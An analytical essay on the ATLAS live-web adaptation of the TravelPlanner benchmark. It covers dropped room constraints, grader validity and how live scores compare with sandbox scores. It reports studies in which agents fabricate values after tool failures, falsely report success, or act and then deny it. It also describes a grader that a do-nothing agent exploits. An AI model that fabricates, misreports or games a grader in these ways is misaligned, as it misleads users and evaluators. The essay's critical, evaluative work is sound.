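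The live version therefore kept a rule that its designers doubted and dropped two kinds of preference that booking sites offer search filters for. Ease of checking, rather than realism, explains this choice. A script can detect a mix of flights and driving from the plan alone, but checking a room constraint requires information from the listing.

### Where booking sites keep the missing facts

Some attributes are harder to reach than others. Some appear in a search summary, some appear only on the listing page or after the guest enters dates, and some are known only to the host.

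Search summaries hold the least information. Google's *民宿 (VacationRental) 结构化数据*, the Chinese edition of a guide for rental sites, explains how a site can add structured data (labelled fields that a search engine can read) to its listings. Users can then see a listing's name, description, pictures, location, rating and reviews in Google's results. The format has a field for room type, and its values, "EntirePlace", "PrivateRoom" and "SharedRoom", match the three types in TravelPlanner's data. But that field is optional, only sites with access to Google's Hotel Center can take part, and Google doesn't guarantee that the data will appear in search results.

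A search filter can supply an attribute that the summary leaves out. If an agent sets Airbnb's filter to "Entire home", every result should be an entire home, even if the summary doesn't say so. ATLAS sent its requests to Google Search, so it had no such filter to set.

The listing page holds much more, including the host's rules, which appear again on the booking confirmation screen. Hosts choose from a list of standard rules and can add others in their own words, according to Airbnb's *Ground rules for guests* (2022). The table below compares TravelPlanner's five room rules with the fields that each company provides. The Airbnb column uses the July 2023 version of the guide.

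| Room rule | Airbnb | Vrbo | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Standard rule | Standard rule, with limits on number, type and size | Optional field |
| Smoking | Standard rule | Standard rule | Optional field |
| Parties | Standard rule on events | Standard rule on events | No field |
| Children under 10 | Host's own words | Standard rule, with age groups | Optional field for "child friendly" |
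| Visitors | Host's own words | Part of the events rule, or host's own words | No field |

Treating "room rule" as one constraint hides these differences. Pets and smoking each have a field in all three columns, but visitors have no field of their own in any. Google's "child friendly" field is a weak match, because a flat can be unsuitable for children without the owner forbidding them.

Other facts depend on the dates. According to Airbnb's guest guide *Hitta ett boende som passar dig*, a search should return only available listings once the guest has entered a destination, dates and number of guests. Prices and minimum stays can also change with the season, so an agent that reads a listing without entering dates may record the wrong values.

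For anything else, the same guide recommends contacting the host, whom Airbnb calls "the best source for all details". A traveller with two large dogs may need to ask even if the listing allows pets. An agent that can't send messages can't get the answer, and neither can a grader that only reads web pages.

Even when any person can look up a fact, an agent may lack permission to read the page. The site can require a login, block automated visitors or forbid them in its terms of use. The evaluator needs to identify these restrictions before the experiment starts.

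The claim that room attributes "are not typically available through real-world search" is therefore plausible for search summaries but not for booking sites as a whole.

### What the agent can find and what the grader can check

A constraint can be checkable by the agent, the grader, both or neither. The agent has to find the attribute with its own tools while it plans, and the grader has to establish the same fact later, often with different tools.

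The two abilities correspond to two standards in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a checklist for designers. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the agent really succeeded whenever the grader gives a positive result. An attribute the agent can't find threatens task validity, since even an excellent planner would fail or have to guess. An attribute the grader can't check threatens outcome validity. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

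TravelPlanner's "no flight" rule is checkable for both, since it depends only on the plan itself.

An agent with a browser might read a host's rule about visitors on the listing page and choose well, but a grader that works from ATLAS's live table couldn't confirm that the choice followed the rule. Zhu and colleagues found a real case of this kind in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Website changes since its release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, often because the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

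Sometimes only the grader can check an attribute. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites, request limits kept agents from completing some tasks, although the grader could still have scored them. The same problem would arise in travel planning if the grader had a full database of house rules while the agent saw only search summaries.

If a host has never mentioned visitors, the constraint is checkable for neither. A better planner wouldn't help, and neither would a better grader.

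The information an agent can find also varies from one run to the next. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 374 tasks based on questions people had posted online. With one agent framework, about 12% of the tasks failed to run because the system was unstable. A single failed search is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is unavailable.

Agents don't always report that they failed to find something. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes tests in which simulated tools returned errors, advertisements and incomplete results. When a task was impossible, the models sometimes distorted the user's request and reported success. A travel agent that can't find a pet policy might similarly book a flat and tell the traveller that dogs are allowed. If the grader can't check the policy either, the agent loses no marks for the false claim.

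### When a missing rule counts as permission

In ATLAS's prompts, "Implicit Allowance" is the instruction to treat anything a listing doesn't forbid as permitted. Whether this is sound depends on what a missing entry means, an old question in database theory.

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two ways to interpret a missing entry. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if it can't be proved from the database. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, we conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves the question open.

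Reiter's example has four teachers (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d*) and a database that lists only *a* and *b* as teaching student *B*. The closed-world answer to "Who does not teach *B*?" is *c* and *d*, while the open-world answer is an empty list, because the database contains no record that anyone does not teach *B*.

In formal terms, the closed-world assumption adds to the database *DB* the negation of every simple fact that *DB* can't prove:

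$$N = \{\neg P(t) : DB \nvdash P(t)\}$$

Here *P* is a relation such as "teaches", and *t* is a combination of people or things. The system then answers questions from *DB* and *N* together. Reiter required that there be "no gaps in our knowledge." If nobody knew whether *a* teaches student *C*, it would be unjustified for the system to assume that *a* doesn't.

TravelPlanner's sandbox meets this condition because its database alone determines the listings' house rules. The scoring script also counts a missing "No pets" rule as permission, so Implicit Allowance matches how the script scores plans.

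A search summary doesn't meet the condition, because it leaves out most of the listing. Suppose that 50 of 100 listings forbid pets, but the summaries reveal only 10 of those prohibitions. The agent rejects those 10 and treats the other 90 as acceptable, although 40 of the 90 (44%) would turn the dog away. In general, if a share *p* of listings forbid pets and the agent sees a share *r* of the prohibitions, the share of wrongly accepted listings is

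$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

If the agent saw 45 of the 50 prohibitions, the error would fall to 5 out of 55, or 9%. In ATLAS's live table, *r* is zero, so the error would be the full 50%.

The closed-world assumption can also give opposite verdicts on the same listing. TravelPlanner records prohibitions, so a missing entry means that pets are allowed. Google's format records permission in a field called "petsAllowed", so a missing entry would mean that they aren't. The verdict would depend on the designer's choice of field rather than on any information about the flat. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown" in both cases.

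Reiter showed that the closed-world assumption can even contradict the data. If a hotel says that one of its two buildings accepts pets but doesn't specify which, the database can't prove that the first building accepts them, or that the second does. So under the assumption, neither building does, which contradicts what the hotel wrote.

Implicit Allowance is easier to defend when the agent has read the whole listing page. Vrbo requires travellers to agree to the house rules before they book, so owners have a reason to publish any rule they care about. A full set of rules that doesn't mention pets is therefore some evidence that pets are allowed, though the owner may have skipped the question.

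If the grader also assumes that a flat is acceptable unless the agent finds a prohibition, an agent can benefit from never opening the listings, because every flat then passes. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that includes some impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counted these as solved if the agent left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

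### Deciding whether to keep a constraint

Zhu and colleagues advise designers to freeze the test environment and not to rely on websites that keep changing. A live-web benchmark breaks this advice on purpose. For flaws that a designer can't avoid, they recommend documenting the attempts to reduce them and measuring their effect, using a sample if resources are short. An evaluator can apply this to one attribute at a time, after asking whether travellers want the constraint at all:

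1. Name the attribute and the values that pass. "Pet-friendly" is too vague, because a listing that doesn't forbid dogs may not explicitly allow them either.
2. Sample listings from the searches that the agents will run. Have two people read each listing page separately and a third settle any disagreements, as Li and colleagues did for the answers to their tasks.
3. Measure coverage. Run the agent's tools on the same listings and count how often they return the attribute.
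4. Measure how often the grader agrees with the people. The checklist asks for such evidence whenever a language model acts as judge. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark of scientific machine-learning tasks, reports this kind of check for the agent that looks for cheating.
5. Repeat the reading after a gap as long as the experiment, and count how many values have changed.
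6. Keep the constraint, improve the tools or drop it.

Suppose an evaluator samples 200 listings and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Room type | Pets | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find it on the listing page | 196 | 170 | 30 |
| Agent finds it in search results | 60 | 24 | 2 |
| Agent finds it after opening the page | 190 | 160 | 22 |
| Grader agrees with the people | 192 of 196 | 160 of 170 | 22 of 30 |
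| Same value two weeks later | 195 of 196 | 166 of 170 | 29 of 30 |

The room type constraint is hard to check because the search tool's results give the room type for only 30% of listings. Opening the listing pages raises this to 95%, and the grader is almost always right about room type. The evaluator should therefore keep the constraint and let the agent open pages.

The pet rule needs a closer look at the grader. Its 94% agreement could be anywhere from about 91% to 98%, given the size of the sample. Some agreement would also occur by chance. If 60% of the 170 listings forbid pets, a grader that always answered "forbidden" would agree with the people 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, compares the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* that chance would produce:

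$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the grader also answers "forbidden" for 60% of the listings, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is good enough to keep the constraint. The 30 listings whose pages don't mention pets should count as unknown, which a grader can record as "undetermined".

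Not every listing has to state an attribute, because a traveller needs only one suitable flat. The prompt for ATLAS's search advisor also treats one suitable option as enough. Whether each query has at least one listing that the agent can confirm is therefore a better test than whether the attribute is "typically" available.

Suppose a search returns ten listings and 40% of those with a known pet policy accept dogs. An agent that opens the pages learns the policy of 80% of listings, so each listing has a 32% chance of being a confirmed match. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.68¹⁰, or 98%. With search results alone, each listing has a 4.8% chance, and the chance of at least one match falls to 39%. Most pet queries would then have no confirmed solution, and the evaluator would have to change the tool or drop the constraint. The calculation assumes independent listings and ignores the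 budget, so the real chances would probably be lower.

A person can check the estimate by trying a sample of the queries with only the agent's tools. The checklist recommends an automatic solver for the same purpose, since one valid solution proves that a task is possible. It also recommends looking for odd results in pilot runs. For example, if every agent fails the easy pet queries, the pet policy may be unavailable.

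No tool would help much with checking the constraint on visitors, because only 15% of the listing pages mention them. The grader's 73% agreement was measured on 30 listings, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 89%. The evaluator should drop this constraint, even though travellers may care about it.

The ban on mixing flights with driving would pass all these measurements, since a script can always check it and the answer never changes. The evaluator should still drop it if travellers don't follow it.

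Readers can judge such decisions only if the evaluator publishes the coverage figures and the number of queries affected. Benchmark designers often omit this information. None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met every item on the reporting part of the checklist, and for eight of them, the designers didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation.

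## Whether excluding unsearchable attributes is fair

Choi and colleagues removed the room constraints because live search doesn't usually return the attributes behind them. They give the reason in a sentence, but it depends on three premises:

1. It is unfair to fail an agent for information it could not obtain.
2. Search does not typically return room types or house rules.
3. Excluding these constraints removes only the unfair part of the test.

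Together, these premises are a good reason not to fail an agent for a fact it couldn't find, but a much weaker reason to ignore how it then handled the traveller's request.

### Failing an agent for a fact it could not find

If no tool reveals whether a flat accepts children, good and poor planners both have to guess, so the check measures luck. A strict grader would fail both, like the one in *MMShopBench* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, which counts a required attribute as satisfied only if it can be confirmed. ATLAS's live table lacks room attributes, so under that policy all 98 affected queries would fail, and no agent could score above 82 out of 180, or 46%.

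However, an agent that can't find a fact still has choices. It can tell the traveller that it couldn't confirm the rule, ask the host, or pick somewhere safer, such as a hotel that advertises family rooms. It can also include the flat in the plan without saying that the rule is unconfirmed.

A grader can tell these responses apart without knowing the rule itself. *AgentHabit* (2026), which studies how agents behave on everyday tasks, sorts responses to missing information into five kinds:

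- asking and waiting for an answer
- asking while carrying on with the work
- carrying on and pointing out the assumptions made
- carrying on as if the assumptions were facts
- leaving out the affected part without explanation

*UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a scoring prompt for tasks where a necessary tool is missing. An agent gets the mark if it says the tool is missing, finds a valid workaround, or does what it can and explains what it couldn't do. It gets nothing for pretending to use the tool or for failing to mention the problem.

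TravelPlanner already fails plans that contain invented details, so it tests honesty about facts as well as planning. This answers a possible defence of exclusion, that the benchmark tests only planning.

Another worry is that agents could earn easy marks by attaching a warning to every plan. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by pairing each task that the agent should complete with a nearly identical one in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

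Judging these admissions is also harder than running a script. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether agents gave honest reasons for not answering. On questions that the agent's tool was never meant to answer, the judge sometimes mistook a truthful refusal for a false excuse. A human annotator rejected all ten such verdicts in a sample. The main analysis left out 336 of the 1,024 test items. A travel grader would therefore need to know exactly which attributes the agent's tools can return.

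Asking questions also burdens users. *RealWorldShop* (2026), another shopping benchmark, instructs its agent to admit uncertainty and ask when the catalogue is incomplete, but the agent may ask an impatient customer only one question before moving on.

These difficulties make the conduct harder to score, but scoring it is still fair because the agent controls what it tells the traveller, even though it can't control whether a listing states its rules.

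### What agents do when an attribute is missing

Excluding unsearchable attributes would lose little if agents reliably admitted what they couldn't find. In recent experiments they often did, but the rate depended heavily on how the tool presented the missing information.

Sethi and colleagues asked for exact values, such as an account balance or a flight's status, that the agent could get only from a tool. They forced the agent to call the tool and made sure the tool never returned a usable answer. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the Gemini 2.5 Pro used in ATLAS. In the main analysis, 97 of the 688 replies (14.1%) were dishonest, and all but one of those presented a false or unusable value as the answer.

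In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents multi-step tasks with files, databases and web requests, then made one of the tools fail. Each task had another way to reach the right answer. In one experiment, they kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the failed tool returned, with 324 runs for each version.

| Experiment | What the tool returned | Dishonest or fabricated answers |
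|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | An error message | 0% |
| Sethi and colleagues | An empty result | 8.1% |
| Sethi and colleagues | A record without the requested field | 14.0% |
| Sethi and colleagues | A record with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | A statement that the data was unavailable | 16.0% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | An empty result | 19.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Part of the data, with no warning | 35.2% |

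The two experiments used different tasks and models, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But in both, agents were most honest when the tool clearly reported a failure. They were also better at finding another way to the answer. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents reached the right answer in 60.5% of runs when the tool reported that the data was unavailable, but in 42.0% when it returned partial data without a warning.

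ATLAS's live table resembles the less obvious failures because it returns a record for each flat with no column for house rules and no message that anything is missing.

A general instruction to be honest may not help much when a tool silently returns partial data, because an agent has to notice a gap before it can report it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% across all types of failure, but rose from 38% to 40% where the tool had silently returned partial data.

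A more specific instruction worked better. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, the number of dishonest replies fell from 97 to 6. Without such a line, only one of 5,111 responses gave a doubtful value with a warning.

In these two experiments, the answer depended on the missing information. In a travel plan, a house rule is one of many requirements, and an agent can deliver an itinerary that looks complete without mentioning the rule. Agents may therefore ignore the rule more often than they invent an answer, but neither experiment measures how often they would ignore it.

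The closest evidence comes from *AgentAbstain*, where agents had to notice for themselves that they shouldn't go ahead. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and abstained from 59.1% of those they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Newer models may do better.

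Models properly refused or asked in about 60% of the runs where they should have. In another 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't explain the problem. In 20% they went ahead as if nothing were wrong, and in nearly 3% they acted and then claimed they hadn't. The tasks covered eight kinds of problem, including contradictory instructions and risky actions, so the figures aren't limited to missing facts.

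An example from *Shopping Companion* (2026) is closer to the travel case. A customer with a toddler and a cat wanted a lizard repellent. The agent recommended an ultrasonic device as "100% safe for humans and pets", relying on the product's title in the search results. The product record it had opened listed only lights, portability and eco-friendliness.

A score based only on the final choice can miss such claims. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) ran eight shopping agents through 160 simulated trials each and checked their statements against the shop's catalogue. Two of the agents were equally accurate about numbers such as prices and stock, but one made false or unsupported claims about other product attributes four times as often as the other.

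### The evaluator's choice of tool

Search summaries often omit room attributes, though booking sites record many of them. Whether an attribute is "searchable" therefore depends partly on the agent's tools. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which benchmarks how ready online merchants are for shopping agents, treats each combination of merchant, customer request and type of agent as a separate case. One agent may be able to read a merchant's site while another can't. The same page can also answer one customer's question but not another's. For example, a dog owner can rule out a listing marked "No pets", but a family may not be able to find out from it whether children are allowed.

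Choi and colleagues chose the search tool and the columns of the table it filled in. If testing agents on room attributes was unfair, that was partly because of these choices, and they could have changed the tool instead of the test.

There may have been good practical reasons not to open every listing. Doing so takes time, some sites block automated visitors, and the search agent was already the slowest part of ATLAS in the live runs. Such limits are normal, and all three systems faced the same ones. But these are practical reasons for excluding attributes, and a reader who sees the word "unrealistic" may conclude that the test lost nothing by excluding them.

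### Whether exclusion removes only the unfair part

Removing the room constraints is like dropping a misprinted exam question, because every agent loses the same checks. TravelPlanner checks each constraint separately, so the remaining checks work as before.

The comparison fails because exam questions are usually independent, while all of a traveller's constraints apply to the same plan. In one of ATLAS's sandbox examples, the travellers wanted a private room that accepted children under 10. Either requirement might have been easy to meet alone, but no listing in the chosen cities met both, so the search advisor suggested trying a different city. Without these requirements, the agent wouldn't have had to find a room that met both or reconsider the route.

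*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill of tracking several needs at once by giving ten models 307 household tasks with hidden constraints, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Some constraints came from the world ("there is no iron at home") and others from the user, who might dislike tools that produce high heat. The benchmark revealed a constraint only after a model proposed a plan that broke it, and the model then had to revise the plan.

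The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on 67.75% of the tasks, and accuracy fell as the number of constraints grew. User constraints alone were harder than world constraints alone, and the two together were hardest. Reminding four of the models of every constraint revealed so far helped them produce plans that met the constraints. But it raised overall accuracy by less than three percentage points for three of the four, so forgetting constraints was not the only difficulty.

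These tasks had about 40 constraints each at the middle level of difficulty, far more than a TravelPlanner request, so the effect may not be the same size there. ATLAS's own sandbox results are more directly relevant. When Choi and colleagues switched off the agent that lists the constraints, the share of plans meeting every hard constraint fell from 74% to 60%, so keeping track of constraints clearly mattered even with only a few per request.

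The sandbox results also suggest that room rules were among the harder requirements. In the experiment that introduced one constraint late, ATLAS passed 86% of all hard constraints when the late one was a cuisine, 79% when it was a room type and 67% when it was a room rule. Part of this difference arises because the cuisine group had fewer hard queries. But the two room groups had similar mixes of queries, and ATLAS still did worse in the room-rule group.

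The live version still tested the skill, because every hard query kept at least two hard constraints and the agent had to coordinate the cities, meals and transport. But it tested the skill less than the sandbox did, particularly for lodging, where only the budget still reflected the traveller's stated wishes.

### A test that covers too little

A test's construct is the ability or quality it is meant to measure, such as reading comprehension. The American psychologist Samuel Messick described two main ways a test can fail to measure its construct. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores also depend on something outside the construct, as when small print makes a reading test partly a test of eyesight.

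If the evaluator keeps the room constraints but gives the agent a tool that can't find room attributes, the scores partly measure the tool, which adds irrelevant variance. Dropping the constraints reduces that variance but causes underrepresentation, because the test no longer covers part of what travellers ask a planner to do.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the score is used to show. The live experiment can support the claim that ATLAS makes better use of feedback than ReAct, because testing that claim doesn't require every kind of constraint. It gives weaker support for claims about "real-world travel planning", the phrase in the ATLAS paper's title, because real travellers have requirements for their rooms.

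Repeating the experiment wouldn't reveal the omission. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, points out that a benchmark can give consistent scores while leaving out part of what it is meant to measure. A second live run might again score 84% and still provide no information about room rules.

Many benchmarks are published with little evidence that they measure the right thing. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark's scores support claims about the ability it is supposed to measure.

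In a checklist based on their findings, Bean and colleagues ask designers to acknowledge any part of the construct they exclude and to measure the construct's components separately. They also ask designers who adapt an older dataset to explain how their changes improve validity and to compare results on the two versions. Choi and colleagues did part of this by naming the excluded constraints and giving a reason in their appendix, but they didn't show that the change improved validity or measure its effect.

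### Three kinds of fairness

A "fair assessment" can mean at least three things: that every competing method faces the same test, that no agent loses marks for something it couldn't have done, or that a plan passes only if it gives the traveller what they asked for.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A couple from Atlanta want to spend three days in Savannah with their six-year-old, for at most $1,200. They ask for a flat that accepts children under 10. This is a medium query whose only hard constraint besides the budget is a room rule. Twenty of the validation queries have this form.

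In the agent's $910 plan, the family drives both ways ($40), eats six meals, each at a different restaurant ($450, at $25 per person per meal), visits three attractions, and stays two nights in a flat ($420, at $70 per person per night). The flat exists, has room for four people, and has no minimum stay that would rule out the trip, but its listing page includes the rule "No children under 10".

| Check | Sandbox rules | Live rules |
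|---|---|---|
| Eight commonsense constraints | Pass | Pass |
| Budget | Pass | Pass |
| Children under 10 allowed | Fail | Not scored |
| Final result | Fail | Pass |

The plan passes in full under the live rules, even though the family can't stay in the flat. It also passes the hallucination check, because the flat, restaurants and attractions are all real.

This result is fair to the agent, which had no way to see the house rules. It is also fair between methods, in that ReAct, ATLAS and the monolithic agent would all have passed with the same plan. But it isn't faithful to the family's request, because the plan broke a requirement they had stated.

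Excluding the same constraints for every method can still help one more than another, and here it may have worked against ATLAS, the system Choi and colleagues were promoting. On the hard sandbox queries, ReAct produced 23 plans that met every commonsense constraint, and 10 of them failed a hard constraint. ATLAS produced 37 such plans, and only 4 failed a hard constraint. Dropping hard constraints could therefore turn up to 10 of ReAct's failures into passes, but only 4 of ATLAS's. Choi and colleagues don't report how many of these failures involved rooms, but if all of them did, exclusion would have cut ATLAS's lead on these queries from 20 plans to 14.

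The loss of faithfulness can be written as a simple formula. Let *K* be the event that a plan passes every constraint the evaluator kept, and *E* the event that it meets every excluded one. The chance that the traveller gets everything they asked for is

$$P(K \text{ and } E) = P(K) \times P(E \mid K)$$

The reduced score is only *P*(*K*), the share of plans that pass the remaining checks. If that share is 80%, and 60% of the flats in the passing plans happen to accept children, only 48% of families get a suitable plan. Nobody can calculate the true figure for ATLAS's live plans, because Choi and colleagues don't report the house rules of the flats in those plans.

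The harm to the traveller also depends on the attribute. Someone who wanted an entire flat and gets a private room may be disappointed but can still stay. A family whose child the host doesn't accept has to find somewhere else. Parents who read the listing before paying lose a few minutes, but if an agent books and accepts the house rules for them, they may not learn of the rule until they arrive.

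An evaluator could avoid the conflict by deleting the room preferences from the requests as well as from the scoring. A passing plan would then meet each request in full. The test would still cover less than real travel planning, but it wouldn't reward an agent for ignoring something the traveller said. ATLAS's live requests probably still included the room preferences.

### If the reduced score becomes a training target

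Several teams have trained models on TravelPlanner's sandbox, so developers might well train on a live version too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and behaviour that earns high scores becomes more common. If the score doesn't cover house rules, training won't reward the model for checking them.

It may even lose by checking. Suppose that one agent reads the rules and books the cheapest flat that accepts children, while another simply books the cheapest flat. Flats that accept children cost a little more, so the careful agent stays within budget on 75% of trips and the careless one on 80%. If 60% of the cheapest flats accept children regardless of whether the trip is within budget, and both agents pass every other check, the results are:

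| Agent | Reduced score | Families who get a suitable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the rules | 75% | 75% |
| Ignores the rules | 80% | 48% |

Training on the reduced score would favour the careless agent. It would do so more strongly if the developer also penalised long runs, because opening listing pages takes extra steps. If the training requests still mentioned children, the model could also learn that it may ignore some of what users tell it. No one has yet trained a travel agent this way in an experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

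Better planning alone is unlikely to fix the problem. In the *AgentAbstain* experiments, models that completed one task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. Liu and colleagues compared successive versions of four model families. The Claude and Gemini families improved at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but held back correctly less often.

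A developer could instead reward agents for admitting what they couldn't find. Sethi and colleagues suggest that their line about whether retrieval succeeded could serve as a training signal. In the Savannah example, an agent would then earn credit for telling the parents that it couldn't confirm whether the flat accepts children, even if neither it nor the grader could see the house rules.

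## Whether live scores can be compared with sandbox scores

ATLAS had a final pass rate of 44.4% in TravelPlanner's sandbox and 83.9% on the live web. The two tests differed, so these scores don't show that the agent plans nearly twice as well with real data. Choi and colleagues don't claim that it does, but a reader could easily infer it because both scores have the same name and come from the same 180 validation queries. The abstract also gives them a few lines apart and mentions only some of the differences between the tests.

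### What changed between the two scores

| Condition | Sandbox (44.4%) | Live web (83.9%) | Likely effect on the live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan scored | First | Third, after two rounds of feedback | Higher |
| Hard constraints | 420 | 279 | Higher |
| Lodging and restaurant searches | By city name only | Cheapest lodging first, restaurants by cuisine | Higher |
| Supply of options | Fixed database | Whatever the search returned | Unclear |
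| Dates and prices | March 2022, with budgets to match | August and September 2025, apparently with the same budgets | Unclear |
| Follow-up searches | Up to 10 | Up to 5 for each plan | Small |
| Fields in a lodging record | Eight | Five | Unclear |
| Check for invented details | Script and database | Language model with a search tool | Unclear |

The published results isolate the effect of only one of these changes, feedback, because Choi and colleagues also scored each system's first live plan. ATLAS passed 80 queries in the sandbox, 47 with its first live plan and 151 with its third. The move to the live web, with everything that changed along with it, therefore reduced passes by 33, and two rounds of feedback then added 104. The reduction is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

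Before any feedback, ReAct did about as well on live data as in the sandbox and ATLAS did worse, even though the live test had a third fewer hard constraints.

The live runs had a lower cap on follow-up searches, but it applied to each plan separately, so ATLAS could have made 15 by its third plan, against 10 in the sandbox. ATLAS also keeps the options it found for earlier plans. The extra searches probably made little difference, since ATLAS had already reached 42.8% in the sandbox with a limit of three.

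Feedback would probably have raised ATLAS's sandbox score too, since telling it two benchmark rules in advance raised that score to 59.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same hint raised the score from 23.3% to 33.3%. ATLAS's second live plans, made after one round of feedback, scored 69.4%. Comparing that with 59.4% is fairer than comparing the live score of 83.9% with the sandbox score of 44.4%, but the conditions still differ because the live feedback also named particular hotels and restaurants to avoid.

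A longer conversation doesn't raise scores by itself. In the sandbox experiment that introduced constraints late, ATLAS passed 39% to 40% of cases with one late constraint and 32% to 34% with two. The later turns there gave the agent more to do, while those in the live experiment gave it feedback on its mistakes.

### The most that rescoring could add

Suppose an evaluator took the finished sandbox plans and rescored them without the two room checks. Some failed plans would now pass, but any plan that broke a commonsense constraint would still fail. If *F* is the original final pass rate and *M* is the commonsense macro rate, the new final pass rate *F′* must lie between them:

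$$F \le F' \le M$$

The largest possible gain is therefore *M* − *F*. The table gives this maximum for the five systems that Choi and colleagues ran in the sandbox with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PMC divides the task among several agents, Reflexion has an agent review its failed attempts, and EvoAgent uses an evolutionary procedure to generate additional agents.

| Method | Final pass rate (%) | Commonsense macro rate (%) | Largest possible gain (points) |
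|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 44.4 | 48.3 | 3.9 |
| PMC | 23.3 | 30.6 | 7.2 |
| Reflexion | 22.2 | 27.2 | 5.0 |
| ReAct | 20.6 | 29.6 | 9.1 |
| EvoAgent | 12.2 | 23.9 | 11.7 |

Even the largest gain would leave ATLAS at 48.3%, far below 83.9%. The true limit on the gain is slightly lower, because one of the seven ATLAS plans that failed only on hard constraints was for an easy query, which never had a room constraint. At most six more plans could pass, a gain of 3.3 points. The same correction lowers the limit to 6.1 points for PMC and 11.1 for EvoAgent.

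Exclusion could have a larger effect on the gaps between methods. ATLAS led PMC by 21 points in the sandbox. If rooms caused all of PMC's eligible failures and none of ATLAS's, rescoring would cut that lead to 15 points. ATLAS's lead over ReAct could shrink from 24 points to about 15, or to 12 if ReAct's commonsense macro rate was the 32.2% implied by the paper's results for each difficulty level. On the first live plans the lead was 5 points, so rescoring alone can't explain the narrowing.

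Whether excluding constraints would narrow or widen ATLAS's lead depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, more of ATLAS's plans than PMC's failed only on hard constraints. Exclusion could have raised ATLAS's score by at most 14.4 points and PMC's by at most 7.2, so it could have widened ATLAS's lead.

All these limits assume the plans stay the same. An agent without room constraints might choose a different city and avoid a bad route, so its plans could also meet more commonsense constraints, which would raise *M*.

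The easy queries give some idea of how much this matters, because they never mentioned rooms. In the sandbox, ATLAS passed 26 of the 60 easy queries (43.3%) and 33 of the 60 hard ones (55%). The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that requests are much easier for ATLAS when the budget is the only hard constraint.

Stating one constraint can even help an agent meet another. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, given all the relevant records, avoided mixing flights with driving in 87.5% of its plans for hard queries and 60.1% for easy ones. Only hard queries can include "no flight" or "no self-driving", and an agent that obeys either one is less likely to mix the two.

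The queries that lost no constraints provide a more direct test. These are the 60 easy queries and the 22 medium ones with a cuisine request, 82 in all. ATLAS's third live plans passed on 151 queries, of which at most 98 had lost a constraint, so at least 53 of the 82 passed. In the sandbox, ATLAS passed 26 easy queries and 21 medium ones, so even if all 21 had cuisine requests, at most 47 of the 82 passed. ATLAS therefore did better live than in the sandbox on queries that kept all their constraints.

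### How the live plans might score on the full test

A related calculation shows how ATLAS's third live plans could have scored if the grader had also checked the rooms. Let *n* be the number of passing plans whose queries had lost a constraint, and let *q* be the share of those plans whose lodging happened to meet the missing constraints. The final pass rate on the full test would be

$$\frac{(151 - n) + qn}{180}$$

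Neither *n* nor *q* is public. Since 98 queries lost a constraint, *n* is at most 98. In the worst case, all 98 passed the reduced test with unsuitable rooms, and only 53 plans (29.4%) would pass the full test. In the best case, every room was suitable and the score stays at 83.9%.

If the number of affected queries were known only to lie between 81 and 120, the floor would be somewhere between 17% and 39%.

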